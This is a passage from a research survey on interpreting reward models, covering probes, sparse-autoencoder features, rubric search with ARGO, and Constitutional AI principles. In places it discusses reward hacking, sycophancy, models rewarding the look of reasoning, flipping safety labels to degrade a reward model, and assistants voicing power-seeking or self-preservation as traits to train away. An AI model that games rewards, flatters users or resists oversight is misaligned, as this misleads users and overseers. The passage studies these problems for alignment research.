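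distance = ‖h − c‖.

The activations for a question about making a pipe bomb, for example, tend to lie close to the harmlessness centres. The researchers take this as a sign that the reward relies on harmlessness.

For example, suppose h has only two numbers and the reward is the first of them, so W = (1, 0). The second number records whether the subject is dangerous, and a harmlessness centre lies at (0, 10). An answer at (2, 9) is about 2.2 from the centre and an answer at (2, 1) is about 9.2 from it, but both have a reward of 2. The method would report much more reliance on harmlessness for one answer than for the other, even though harmlessness has no effect on either reward.

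Another difficulty is that the harmlessness centres come from a safety dataset and the rest from HelpSteer. A question about bombs may lie close to the harmlessness centres because safety datasets contain many such questions, regardless of how the model calculates its reward.

While training a policy with PPO, Huo and colleagues discarded every answer whose activations were far from all the centres, on the theory that its reward was unreliable. The resulting policy had a win rate of 62.5%, against 57.3% with no filter and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of answers at random. So distance helps to identify rewards that are better left out of training.

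However, this result doesn't depend on the six properties being meaningful. In a follow-up, the method reached 63.0% with one centre per property, compared with 63.5% with two. A single centre can only show whether an answer resembles the data in general, not whether it is harmful or correct. The filter probably works by removing unfamiliar answers, which would help even if the reward model used none of the six properties.

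There is a more direct calculation for the last layer. Moving the activations by an amount a along a direction v changes the reward by

change in reward = a · (v · W).

A researcher could take v from a correctness probe and check whether this change is larger than for random directions. But the direction that best predicts correctness may also encode length or tone. Editing the answer avoids that problem if the edit changes only correctness.

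### Splitting activations into features

A probe needs a property to look for. A sparse autoencoder starts without one. It rewrites a list of activations x as a much longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild x from it:

z = TopK( W_enc · (x − b) ), x̂ = W_dec · z + b.

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights to make x̂ as close to x as possible. Because only a few entries can be active at once, each tends to respond to one recognizable kind of text. Researchers call these entries features and work out what each represents by examining the texts that activate it.

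Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, put such a network inside a reward model, which they call SARM. They first trained the autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using 50 million text sequences and only the final token of each sentence. For a model with 4,096 activations, this gives 65,536 features, of which no more than 192 are active at a time. They then removed all the later layers and attached a linear head to the features. The reward is

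r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … ,

so every score is an exact sum of contributions from the active features. Finally, they trained the head and the remaining Llama layers on about 80,000 preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, keeping the autoencoder fixed.

This design removes most of the uncertainty about whether the score uses a feature, because any active feature with a nonzero weight contributes to it. It is still uncertain whether a feature's name is accurate. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe features from the texts that activated them. It described a feature with a negative weight as harmful actions and advice, which fits examples about stealing credit cards and deleting evidence. It described one with a positive weight as ethical considerations, but the examples include a stock offer to answer any further questions.

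Another feature with a positive weight responds to calculations and programming. It could be active for any answer that contains mathematics, right or wrong, so its positive weight does not necessarily mean that the model rewards sound reasoning. When both answers to a question contain calculations, the feature may contribute about the same to each. None of the four features that Zhang and colleagues present in detail separates true statements from false ones.

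Zhang and colleagues also tried to change the model's preferences. They chose the feature most strongly associated with preferred answers in a safety dataset, multiplied its weight by a constant, and scored answers from RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench. Scores rose clearly for the preferred answers to safety questions and hardly moved for everything else, including the rejected answers to the same questions. They show this in a graph but don't report the size of the change.

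Part of this result follows from arithmetic. Multiplying a feature's weight w by c changes each score by (c − 1)·w·z, so it must change the scores of answers in which the feature is active and no others. The informative finding is that the feature was active mostly in safe answers, though it may represent safety broadly or only the wording of refusals. The experiment did not include training a policy on the altered scores.

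The features seem to improve the model as a whole. SARM with 4.3 billion parameters scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, and 68.4 when Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained autoencoder with random weights of the same size. But the benefit was uneven. The factuality score rose from 65.7 to 68.5 and the mathematics score fell from 64.5 to 63.9, while the largest gain, from 64.9 to 79.6, was in the benchmark's Ties section.

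### Changing the data instead of the model

Features can also help to identify the preference pairs that taught a criterion. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related pairs. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of these reward models and gave each of its 16,384 features a score

s = (a⁺ − a⁻) / (a⁺ + a⁻ + C),

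where a⁺ is the feature's total activation over all preferred answers, a⁻ is its total over all rejected answers, and C is a constant that keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. If a feature totals 300 in preferred answers and 100 in rejected ones, and C is 100, then s is 0.4.

Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the safety relevance of the features with the most extreme scores, and kept the 32 that received the highest rating. In a check on 500 features, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same rating more than 80% of the time. The researchers used these 32 features to measure how strongly each pair favoured safe behaviour. They then reversed the labels of the pairs that favoured it most and trained new reward models on the altered data.

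Reversing the labels on 0.5% of the pairs, roughly 500, selected using the 32 features, lowered the smaller model's safety score on RewardBench from 92.3 to 83.1. Reversing 5% lowered it to 71.8, while reversing 5% at random left it at 92.8. Selecting 5% by the gap between the original model's own scores lowered safety to 77.7, but it also lowered the score for ordinary chat from 89.4 to 57.5. With the 32 features, the chat score rose slightly to 91.3. The larger model gave similar results.

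Removing data had a smaller effect. When Shi and colleagues deleted the 4% of pairs that favoured safe behaviour least, the safety score rose from 92.3 to 94.2 in the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 in the larger one. Deleting more pairs did not improve safety further.

This is strong evidence that the features identify the data from which reward models learn about safety. It is weaker evidence about how the original model calculates a score, because nobody switched off a feature in that model, and a feature could mark the right pairs without affecting the reward.

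The feature names may also mislead. The top-ranked feature had a score of 0.59, so it was more active in the preferred, safer answers, but GPT-4o described it as content that promotes or engages in harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Perhaps the feature responds to discussion of harm, including refusals that name the harm. A developer who relied on the description alone might remove the feature and make the reward model less safe.

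### Truthfulness without a trained reward model

Both of these studies concentrate on safety. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) also tested truthfulness in *SparseRM*, but they took the activations from ordinary chat models without training those models on preferences. They compared how often each feature of an existing sparse autoencoder was active in preferred and in rejected answers, then selected the 128 features most skewed towards preferred answers and the 128 most skewed towards rejected ones. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activations, and a small scoring network took as input the strength of an answer's activations along these 256 directions.

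They built about 2,500 pairs of true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and used 40% of them for training. With activations from Google's Gemma-2-9B-it, the scoring network rated the true answer higher in 93.6% of test pairs. This suggests that a chat model holds much readable information about truthfulness before anyone trains it as a reward model.

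The individual features matter much less than the method suggests. Accuracy was still 90.7% when random directions replaced the selected ones, and it was 93.6% again with all the activations. So truthfulness, or something that accompanies it, seems to be spread across the activations rather than concentrated in a few features. The scoring network may also have learned patterns in how TruthfulQA phrases its false answers, since the training and test pairs came from the same source.

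Liu and colleagues then used SparseRM to filter data for training policies. A language model wrote pairs of correct and incorrect answers, SparseRM discarded the pairs in which the supposedly correct answer scored lower, and the researchers trained on the rest with DPO. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions with one right answer, the trained Gemma-2-9B-it scored 65.2%, compared with 62.0% without the filter and 64.9% with a filter that used all the activations. Information about truthfulness can therefore improve a policy once a developer trains a score to use it, although the test again came from the benchmark that had supplied the training pairs. These results don't show that a reward model trained on general preferences uses the information in the same way.

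### Factors and named concepts

Another approach is to build separate parts into the reward from the start. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, write the reward as

r = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … ,

where each θ is the strength of a factor in one answer and each Φ is the importance of that factor across all answers. None of these numbers can be negative. The model also treats them as uncertain, and starts from the assumption that most are close to zero. An answer should then activate only a few factors, and factors that rarely help to predict preferences should lose their importance. Duan and colleagues report that this reduces reward hacking and makes the reward easier to interpret.

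Every contribution is zero or positive, so a fault such as a false claim has no penalty of its own. It can lower the reward only by weakening a factor that would otherwise have added to it. The factors also have no names, and sparsity doesn't guarantee that they are the right ones. If labellers choose the longer answer in most pairs, length reliably predicts their choices and may remain an important factor.

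In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) name the criteria before training the reward model. The model predicts scores for ten concepts, including correctness, truthfulness and verbosity, and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. This design is called a concept bottleneck because the reward can depend on the answer only through the concept scores. GPT-4o supplied the training labels by judging which of two answers was better on a given concept. To reduce labelling, the method requests the labels estimated to be most informative.

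This made the concept scores accurate faster than requesting labels at random, but barely changed how well the model predicted overall preferences. Less accurate concept scores apparently predict preferences about as well. One possible reason is that training also adjusts each concept score to help predict the preference, so the "correctness" score can also carry information about length or style.

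Laguna and colleagues also found that pretraining data can make it hard to tell where a concept came from. They took their activations from Llama 2, which Meta released before the preference dataset existed. Newer language models had probably been pretrained on the dataset. Their activations already correlated strongly with the concepts, and extra concept labels brought no improvement. A probe on such a model could succeed because the test material was in the model's pretraining data.

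### An audit of ArmoRM's labels

ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, has 19 separate outputs, or heads, with labels such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Each head is a linear layer on the same activations, much like a probe, and a small network sets each head's weight in the final score based on the prompt. On the hard version of MRMBench, the scores of ArmoRM and another reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA-3-RM-v0.1, match on each of the six properties. This would be expected if the two share their activations and differ only in the layers on top. Laguna and colleagues criticize ArmoRM for repeating some concepts, drawing its labels unevenly from different datasets and not evaluating the individual concepts.

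An informal audit later tested each head separately. A head passed if it ranked at least 65% of answer pairs the way people had and if the score gaps were reliably in the right direction. Only one of the 19 heads passed on 800 pairs from hh-rlhf, an Anthropic dataset in which people chose the more helpful or the less harmful answer. Seventeen passed on RewardBench, and 18 passed on HelpSteer2, a successor to HelpSteer.

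The result on hh-rlhf is weaker evidence against the heads than it seems. A head had to do much better than chance to pass, and at least three of those that failed still ranked between 57% and 61% of the pairs correctly, which is more than luck would explain. A head can also measure its property well without matching people's choices. The verbosity head matched them in only 39% of pairs, but a perfect measure of verbosity would do the same if people had chosen the less verbose answer in 61% of pairs.

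The audit therefore also used pairs from HelpSteer2 that differed by at least two points on one property and by no more than one point on the others. The verbosity head ranked 95% of the verbosity pairs correctly, and the complexity head ranked 86% of the complexity pairs correctly, though there were only 35 complexity pairs. The correctness head ranked 64.5% of its pairs correctly, about the same as its 64.3% on ordinary pairs from the dataset. On the helpfulness pairs, four other heads did better than the helpfulness head.

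The audit covers only one model, and the other properties could still differ slightly within each pair. But the pattern is plausible, because verbosity is easy to see, while judging correctness usually takes knowledge of the subject. Scores from the helpfulness and correctness heads were also highly correlated (0.94), so the heads distinguish the two qualities less well than their separate labels suggest.

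### Accuracy and completeness

There is evidence that information about accuracy can be read from inside a model, and that reward models can often rank factual answers correctly. SARM scored 68.5 on the factuality part of RewardBench 2. This score is based on the final reward, so it doesn't depend on how anyone interprets a feature. GPT-4.1, prompted as a judge, scored 82.9 on the same part. MRMBench suggests that reward models contain some information about correctness, but its scores don't show how much of it came from preference training. SparseRM reports much higher figures for truthfulness, but they are for chat models and come from a single benchmark.

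None of the interventions changed accuracy alone. SARM's altered feature and SAFER's reversed labels both concerned safety. The 2026 methods discussed earlier, DynaCF and the factored causal approach, reduce the influence of surface features such as length, but this doesn't show that a true statement raises the score. A direct test could replace a true claim with a false one, as proposed earlier, and record how the activations change. Researchers would then make the same change to the activations for other answers. If the scores of those answers fell, and random changes of equal size had little effect, this would show that accuracy can be read from the activations and that the reward model uses it to score answers.

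The evidence on completeness is much thinner because these studies did not test it separately. HelpSteer's top rating for correctness goes only to answers that contain no false information and omit no necessary detail. The next rating down is for answers that are mostly accurate "with a small amount of missing information". In the hard version of MRMBench, that rating becomes the label "partially correct", which Huo and colleagues describe as covering answers with some false or misleading content. An accurate answer that omits a step can therefore get the same label as one that contains an error, so a probe trained on these labels can't learn to separate the two.

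Length is a poor measure of completeness, because a long answer can omit the one warning a patient needs and a two-sentence answer can cover everything. To test accuracy and completeness separately, researchers would need four versions of each answer, all the same length: accurate and complete, accurate but incomplete, inaccurate but complete, and neither. Without such a test, they cannot tell whether a reward model that scores detailed answers highly is responding to what the answers cover or only to their length.

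## Putting a reward model's learned criteria into words

Researchers can search for a written rubric that leads a judge to the same verdicts as a reward model, instead of examining the model's activations. If the judge and the reward model keep agreeing, the rubric may describe what the reward model has learned. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method from OpenAI, called ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization).

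### How ARGO searches for a rubric

ARGO starts with pairs of answers to the same prompt. For each pair, the reward model's scores give a probability p that the first answer is better, and a judge prompted with a candidate rubric gives its own probability q. ARGO looks for the rubric with the lowest average divergence,

KL = p · ln(p / q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p) / (1 − q)).

The divergence is zero when the two probabilities match. In the mitochondria example, RM-Mistral-7B's scores implied a probability of about 0.9 for the short, correct answer. A judge at 0.6 would add 0.23 to the divergence, and a judge at 0.1 would add 1.76. If the reward model is at 0.55 and the judge is at 0.45, they favor different answers, but the divergence is only 0.02. The search therefore concentrates on pairs where the reward model is confident.

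To find good rubrics, ARGO trains a policy to write them. In each round, the policy writes a batch of rubrics, each with criteria, descriptions and a scoring scheme. The judge, a fixed reasoning model, applies each rubric to the training pairs, and the rubric's score is the judge's agreement with the reward model. A reinforcement learning update then makes high-scoring rubrics more likely, and ARGO rewrites the policy's prompt to reflect what worked and failed in that round.

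The result is one rubric for a whole domain, which Sodhi and colleagues consider too coarse when a domain includes, for example, both sales reports and legal documents. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) instead uses preference pairs to train a model to write a rubric for each prompt, but these rubrics are used as a reward, not to explain an existing reward model.

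### Two groups of raters

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models, each trained on the preferences of a different group. Population A resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, and population B consisted of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better.

One of the best rubrics for population A ranks relevance first, concrete deliverables such as code, lists and names second, and accuracy and sound reasoning fourth. It describes the deliverables as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also notes an apparent preference for answers that confidently confirm the user's premise. The rubric for population B ranks giving exactly the requested answer, with few extras, first, and factual and technical integrity second. It penalizes invented details and false claims of having done something, such as sending an email.

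Taken at face value, these criteria imply that the reward model for population A has learned to reward accuracy but will give up some of it for usable content. It might score a list of five functions of mitochondria, one of them slightly wrong, above a short error-free paragraph. Sodhi and colleagues warn that a policy trained on this reward could confidently deliver what users ask for while hallucinating more, and they compare the risk of flattery to the GPT-4o sycophancy case. Such biases are plausible, since *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured five high-quality reward models and found persistent problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence.

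However, the two populations judged different prompts and answers. If population A asked for code and lists more often, deliverables would matter more in its data even if both groups had the same tastes. Applying both reward models to the same pairs would help separate these explanations.

ARGO also produced a rubric for a reward model that scores the appearance of web pages. The rubric gave most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to whether the page worked. In one pair, the reward model gave a higher score to the page with the stronger layout, even though its buttons were broken. A developer can test a criterion this specific by breaking the buttons on a good page and scoring it again.

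### Why the rubrics became simpler

During the first 200 training steps for population B, the rubrics relied on gates and caps. For example, an invented citation limited the overall score to 3. Such rules are easy to misapply, and one mistake can outweigh everything else the judge got right. Suppose two answers deserve 8 and 5. If the judge wrongly caps the better answer at 3, that answer loses to the one scored 5. If the cap applies to both, they tie at 3, even when the reward model strongly prefers one.

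Over the next 400 steps, the rubrics used percentage weights, such as 30% for fulfilling the task and 20% for accuracy. After step 600, most gates and weights disappeared, and the judge combined the criteria without a set formula. Agreement with the reward model rose sharply twice, at about the times the rubric style changed. Sodhi and colleagues attribute the increases to the simpler scoring, but they report no test that removed only the gates from a rubric.

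The simpler rubrics also lack weights, such as 20% for accuracy, so the judge has to decide how much each criterion counts. These rubrics best matched the reward model, but they may reveal less about how it balances accuracy against usefulness.

### Reward model labels and human labels

For population A, rubrics trained on the reward model's labels were about 76% accurate on held-out data, compared with about 64% for rubrics trained on the raters' own choices. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model smooths out noise in human preferences. A rater who misreads an answer creates a label that no sensible rubric can predict, but a reward model trained on many labels may learn to ignore such mistakes. This smoothing can also remove real preferences that only a minority holds.

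The 12-point gap may overstate the benefit. Sodhi and colleagues don't specify whether accuracy in this comparison means agreement with the reward model or with people. In their main results, it means agreement with the reward model. If the same is true here, only the rubrics trained on human choices were tested on a different kind of label from the one they were trained on.

The 76% also lacks a baseline, because Sodhi and colleagues don't report how often the judge without a rubric agrees with the reward model. A capable judge already prefers relevant, accurate and clear answers, so it might agree on many pairs anyway.

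### Principles from human choices

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) had earlier dealt with this problem by reversing the labels. Its goal was to explain human preference data, not a reward model. The algorithm shows a language model one labelled pair at a time and asks for principles that would explain the choice. It groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, and tests how often each one points to the answer people chose. The principles that help most become the constitution.

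On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons labelled by people, GPT-4o did about as well without a constitution as with one, because it already shared most of the preferences. Findeis and colleagues then reversed every label and derived new constitutions from 65 pairs. On 65 other pairs, GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels 27% of the time without a constitution and 66% with one. When they used 324 pairs to derive the constitutions and 324 to test them, the figures were 34% and 61%. The constitutions must have carried information about the labels, since they moved GPT-4o against its own preferences. Running ARGO on a reward model's reversed verdicts would be a comparable test.

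Agreement also depends on how well the judge can apply the written principles. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker model, did no better than chance when given the same constitutions for the reversed labels. A low score can therefore mean that the principles are wrong or that the judge can't follow them.

Some of the principles pointed to possible biases. Choosing the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57.1% of the relevant choices in Chatbot Arena, a large collection of public votes on chatbot answers, and 57.7% in PRISM. Findeis and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean raters deliberately chose padded answers. Several constitutions may explain the same choices equally well, and a short list of principles inevitably loses detail.

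### Features from preference data

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) convert each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder turns the difference into 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A language model names each feature by examining pairs in which that feature is strong, and a regression estimates how the feature affects an answer's chance of being preferred when length is held constant.

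Movva and colleagues compared these features with a reward model fine-tuned from Llama 3.2 3B to find out how much of people's choices the features explain. The scores below are AUC values, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. The last column gives the features' improvement over guessing as a share of the reward model's improvement.

| Dataset | Features | Reward model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
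| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| hh-rlhf | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

On LMArena, a few features predict people's choices almost as well as a trained reward model does, but on hh-rlhf they miss most of what the reward model has learned. One possible reason is that the features come from the answers alone, so they can't easily capture whether an answer is right for its prompt.

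The method is poorly suited to testing whether people reward accuracy. Movva and colleagues removed mathematics, coding and other questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to represent correctness. The remaining features mostly concern style, tone, topic and refusals. On LMArena, refusing a request lowered an answer's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and formatting such as headings and lists raised it by 19.

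Across five datasets, 43 of the 50 leading features significantly predicted people's choices, compared with 28 of 50 principles from Inverse Constitutional AI. The principles tended to be broader, and none captured the LMArena users' preference for unsafe answers over refusals.

A more complex model can predict choices better. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) divides a reward model into 20 specialized parts and reports 83.8% accuracy on a large mixed dataset, compared with 60.4% for Movva and colleagues' method. But a description such as "asks for advice, feedback, or discussion" identifies the prompts a part handles, not what it rewards in an answer.

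It is also hard to know how much a list of named criteria leaves out. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, asked a language model for reasons to choose each option in a pair, then condensed the reasons into a small set of dimensions. These dimensions covered 14–17% of the variation between options for moral dilemmas, films and wines, but only 6% for language model answers. Much of the remaining variation may not matter to anyone, but it could still reflect many criteria that the list doesn't name.

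In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, Wojtowicz and colleagues also let people correct the preferences the system had inferred from their choices, and the corrections improved its predictions. A reward model can't correct an explanation this way, so researchers have to rely on edited answers.

### Same verdicts, different reasons

A rubric can reproduce a reward model's verdicts without describing how the model reaches them. For example, accuracy and length predicted the same labels in the earlier hypothetical dataset. In the Community Alignment dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that people seemed to be rejecting the topic because it was irrelevant to their questions. A rubric that penalized sustainability would match those choices, but it would wrongly mark down relevant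 answers when a user asked about the topic.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to explain why a reward model had scored one answer above another, with explanations such as "uses bullet points or labels for clarity". They tested the explanations on three reward models, including RM-Mistral-7B. In one test, a judge read an explanation and both answers, and chose the answer that fitted the explanation better. In a stricter test, another model added the described behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passed if the reward rose after the addition and fell after the removal.

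For the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, the best explanations pointed to the preferred answer 91.6% of the time, but only 48.4% of them passed the rewriting test in both directions. For RM-Mistral-7B, the figures were 87.5% and 45.3%. Explanations written by GPT-4o, which had not learned from rewriting results, did worse on both tests. An explanation can therefore point reliably to the preferred answer even if changing the property it describes does not move the score in the expected direction.

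The rewriting test can reject a correct explanation if the rewrite is clumsy, and an edit can change more than the property being tested. For example, one explanation cited directness as a strength of an answer about whether cattle can fly. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to a confused answer raised its reward from 0.30 to 3.03, but it also made the answer more clearly correct, so the gain could have come from accuracy as well as directness.

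Another example suggests that RM-Mistral-7B can reward the appearance of reasoning. It scored two wrong answers to the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is v = −1. One answer worked through faulty steps to get 24 and received a reward of 4.81. The other gave only the number 4 and received 2.39. Adding steps to the short answer raised its reward by 1.31, and removing them from the long one lowered it by 3.59. A judge might still attribute this preference to "sound reasoning". This is only one example, but it shows why a criterion such as "Accuracy & Sound Reasoning" in an ARGO rubric needs a test with false answers that look well reasoned.

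### Does editing the criteria change the policy?

Even an imperfect description could be useful if editing it changed the trained policy as intended. Sodhi and colleagues leave open whether this works, but they propose editing a learned rubric, training a policy against a judge that uses the edited version, and checking whether the targeted behaviour changes without causing new problems.

There is evidence that written criteria can help repair a reward model. Movva et al. reversed the labels of the 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a new reward model. Safety accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (chance is 25%), with no clear loss elsewhere. He et al. used their explanations to identify habits that RM-Mistral-7B seemed to reward, such as padding and polished wording. They added these habits to rejected answers and trained the model further.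 Its score on a test of resistance to reward hacking rose from 70.2 to 78.7, compared with 76.2 after training on the same amount of ordinary preference data. Neither group then trained a policy on its repaired reward model.

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) did train policies, but with a rubric derived from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. A language model turned the constitution into 329 criteria, and the experiments used 89 of them. The reward was a weighted sum of an answer's scores on these criteria. The researchers fitted the initial weights to rankings made by a language model that had been given the constitution. When Google's Gemma 3 12B supplied the rankings, sycophancy had a positive weight, even though the constitution discourages it.

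The researchers then changed selected weights, picked the highest-scoring answer to each prompt from a fixed pool, and fine-tuned the policy on those answers. Penalizing sycophancy made the policy's ratings of a text depend less on whether the user claimed to like it, including for a type of text absent from training. Changing the weights on liberal and conservative arguments shifted the policy's political lean with little effect on harmfulness. Raising the weight on helpfulness made answers more helpful but also more harmful.

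These results show that editing written criteria can produce the intended change, but this is harder with ARGO, whose rubric only approximates a separate reward model. Gaebler and colleagues edited a reward that consisted entirely of the rubric, so they knew exactly what each weight contributed. Replacing ARGO's reward model with a judge and an edited rubric would also change the reward wherever the original rubric and the reward model disagreed. Gaebler and colleagues also didn't let the policy search for new high-scoring answers during training, as it would under GRPO, so they couldn't test whether it would exploit gaps in the edited rubric. Researchers could test ARGO itself by removing the allowance for minor inaccuracies from population A's rubric, training one policy with the original rubric and another with the edited one, and counting the factual errors in their answers.

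## Giving principles to the labeller or to the reward model

A developer who knows which principles a reward model should apply can write them down before training instead of trying to recover them afterwards. The reward model still has to infer the principles from the labels if only an AI labeller is given them, but it can apply them directly if they are included in its input.

### Constitutional AI

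In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harm. People supplied 16 principles and a few worked examples, which a language model used to revise responses and to label which ones were less harmful. The researchers still used human labels to train the assistant to be helpful.

The researchers first used the principles to improve answers. They took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model recommended an app. They then asked it to point out what was harmful in its answer and to rewrite the answer in light of that critique. The new version advised against hacking because it invades the neighbour's privacy. They repeated this process four times for each of 182,831 prompts, using a randomly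 chosen principle each time. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers and ordinary helpful ones.

At this stage, the number of principles in the constitution had little effect on harmlessness scores. Bai and colleagues expected a longer list to produce more varied answers, but did not measure this. For large models, skipping the critique also made almost no difference, and the 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated.

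The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each prompt. A separate language model, the labeller, received the prompt, both answers and one of 16 principles, again chosen at random. One principle is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers used the probabilities that the labeller gave to the two options as labels. They combined these comparisons with 135,296 human judgments of helpfulness, trained a scalar reward model on the mixture, and used its scores to train the policy.

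The reward model never received the principles. If q is the labeller's probability for the first answer and p is the reward model's, the loss for a pair is

loss = −q · ln p − (1 − q) · ln(1 − p),

which is lowest when p equals q. Similar pairs get labels under different principles, so the best the reward model can do is match the average. For example, suppose a principle about harm gives a blunt refusal a probability of 0.8 against a gentler answer, and a principle about politeness gives it 0.4. If the labeller applies each principle to half of such pairs, the reward model learns a probability of 0.6, or a score gap of about 0.4. Two principles that both gave 0.6 would have the same effect. A developer can't tell these cases apart from the scores, or switch off the politeness principle later.

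Bai and colleagues also let the labeller reason before choosing, which made its probabilities almost always close to 0 or 1. Policies trained on such labels gave more extreme answers. Limiting the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6 worked better. In the formula above, a label of 0.99 trains the reward model towards a score gap of 4.6, while a label of 0.6 trains it towards a gap of only 0.4.

Crowdworkers found the resulting policies less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than policies trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harm. But the test instructions told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The human harm labels predated that instruction, and Bai and colleagues suspect that those labels rewarded evasiveness. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the principles matching the test instructions more closely than the human labels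 did, and human labellers with updated instructions might have narrowed the gap.

With too much training, the policies became harsh towards users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The reward model apparently learned to reward comforting language for its own sake. Bai and colleagues reworded some principles to discourage accusatory and exaggerated answers, which seemed to help, though they report no measurement. Any such change requires new labels and a new reward model.

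### One general principle or many specific ones

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tested how detailed a constitution needs to be. Their specific constitution had four principles for each of five traits: stated desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication, a tendency to seek risk, and insistence on having an identity. Their general constitution contained only the principle of doing what is best for humanity, worded in nine ways.

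In the most controlled comparison, the labeller applied each constitution to the same questions and the same pairs of answers, so only the principles differed. The researchers tested the two reward models on nine sets of about 1,000 questions on these traits and closely related ones. One question is whether the assistant would say it should shape politics and the economy to serve its own goals.

The specific constitution did slightly better on average, and the general one came close on several traits. The general constitution was weakest on self-identity, where its reward model preferred the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that an AI's insistence on an identity has little obvious connection with the good of humanity. But the general constitution produced the better reward model for ordinary harmfulness, which the specific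 constitution did not mention, when tested on 500 comparisons on which four crowdworkers had agreed. A general principle can therefore cover faults that nobody listed, although specific principles help with the faults they name.

The general constitution seemed to work on the nine trait tests only when the reward model had 175 billion parameters. Smaller reward models trained on the same labels did much worse, so the labeller's understanding of the principles can't explain the difference. The labels contained the standard, but the smaller models failed to infer it. This threshold applies to Anthropic's 2023 models, and a smaller model today may well do better.

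Reward models trained with the same specific principles also learned more from answers written by a 6.4-billion-parameter model than from those written by a 175-billion-parameter one, possibly because the smaller model's answers were more varied. A reward model can learn little from comparing two nearly identical answers, whatever the principle.

Kundu and colleagues then trained a policy with the general constitution. Crowdworkers found it almost as helpful and harmless as one trained with the original Constitutional AI method, and it expressed less desire for power. But a general principle leaves the labelling model to decide what is good for humanity. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) warns that the model will interpret the principle based on its training data, which can favour the perspectives best represented in that data, and that developers may find this hard to detect before deployment.

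More recently, *C3AI* (2025) chose principles systematically. It started with 58 principles from Anthropic and 300 conversations about harmlessness, and kept 15 of the principles for training. These include a broad one called "Humanity First" and four specific ones about cultural sensitivity. When applied to a wider set of 185 principles, the same method kept 14, including "Influence Maximization" and "Risk Embrace". As these names suggest, an informative principle may not be one that a developer would want to enforce.

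A constitution can also supply the reward directly, as in Gaebler and colleagues' experiments.

### A pair whose ranking reverses

When the principle is part of the reward model's input, the same answer can have different scores. Suppose a user asks what mitochondria do. One answer explains in a sentence that they supply the cell with usable energy. The other is also correct, but takes three paragraphs to cover the stages of respiration, heat production and the role of mitochondria in cell death. The reward model estimates the probability that an answer satisfies the stated principle, and the reward is ln P(yes) − ln P(no). With invented probabilities, the rewards could be:

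| Principle | Short answer: P(yes) | Short answer: reward | Long answer: P(yes) | Long answer: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be thorough | 0.30 | −0.85 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Be brief | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.20 | −1.39 |

If the two answers form a GRPO group, training reinforces the long one under the first principle and the short one under the second. A conventional reward model can't do this because it gives each answer only one score. If an AI labeller always followed the first principle on half of such pairs and the second on the other half, the average label would be 0.5. The reward model would learn to score the two answers equally, so training would reinforce neither.

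Giving principles to the reward model lets a developer change the evaluation standard by editing a sentence, without collecting new labels or training a new reward model. But the reward model has to interpret and apply the edited principle correctly, even when it differs from the principles used in training.

### How SALMON learned to follow principles

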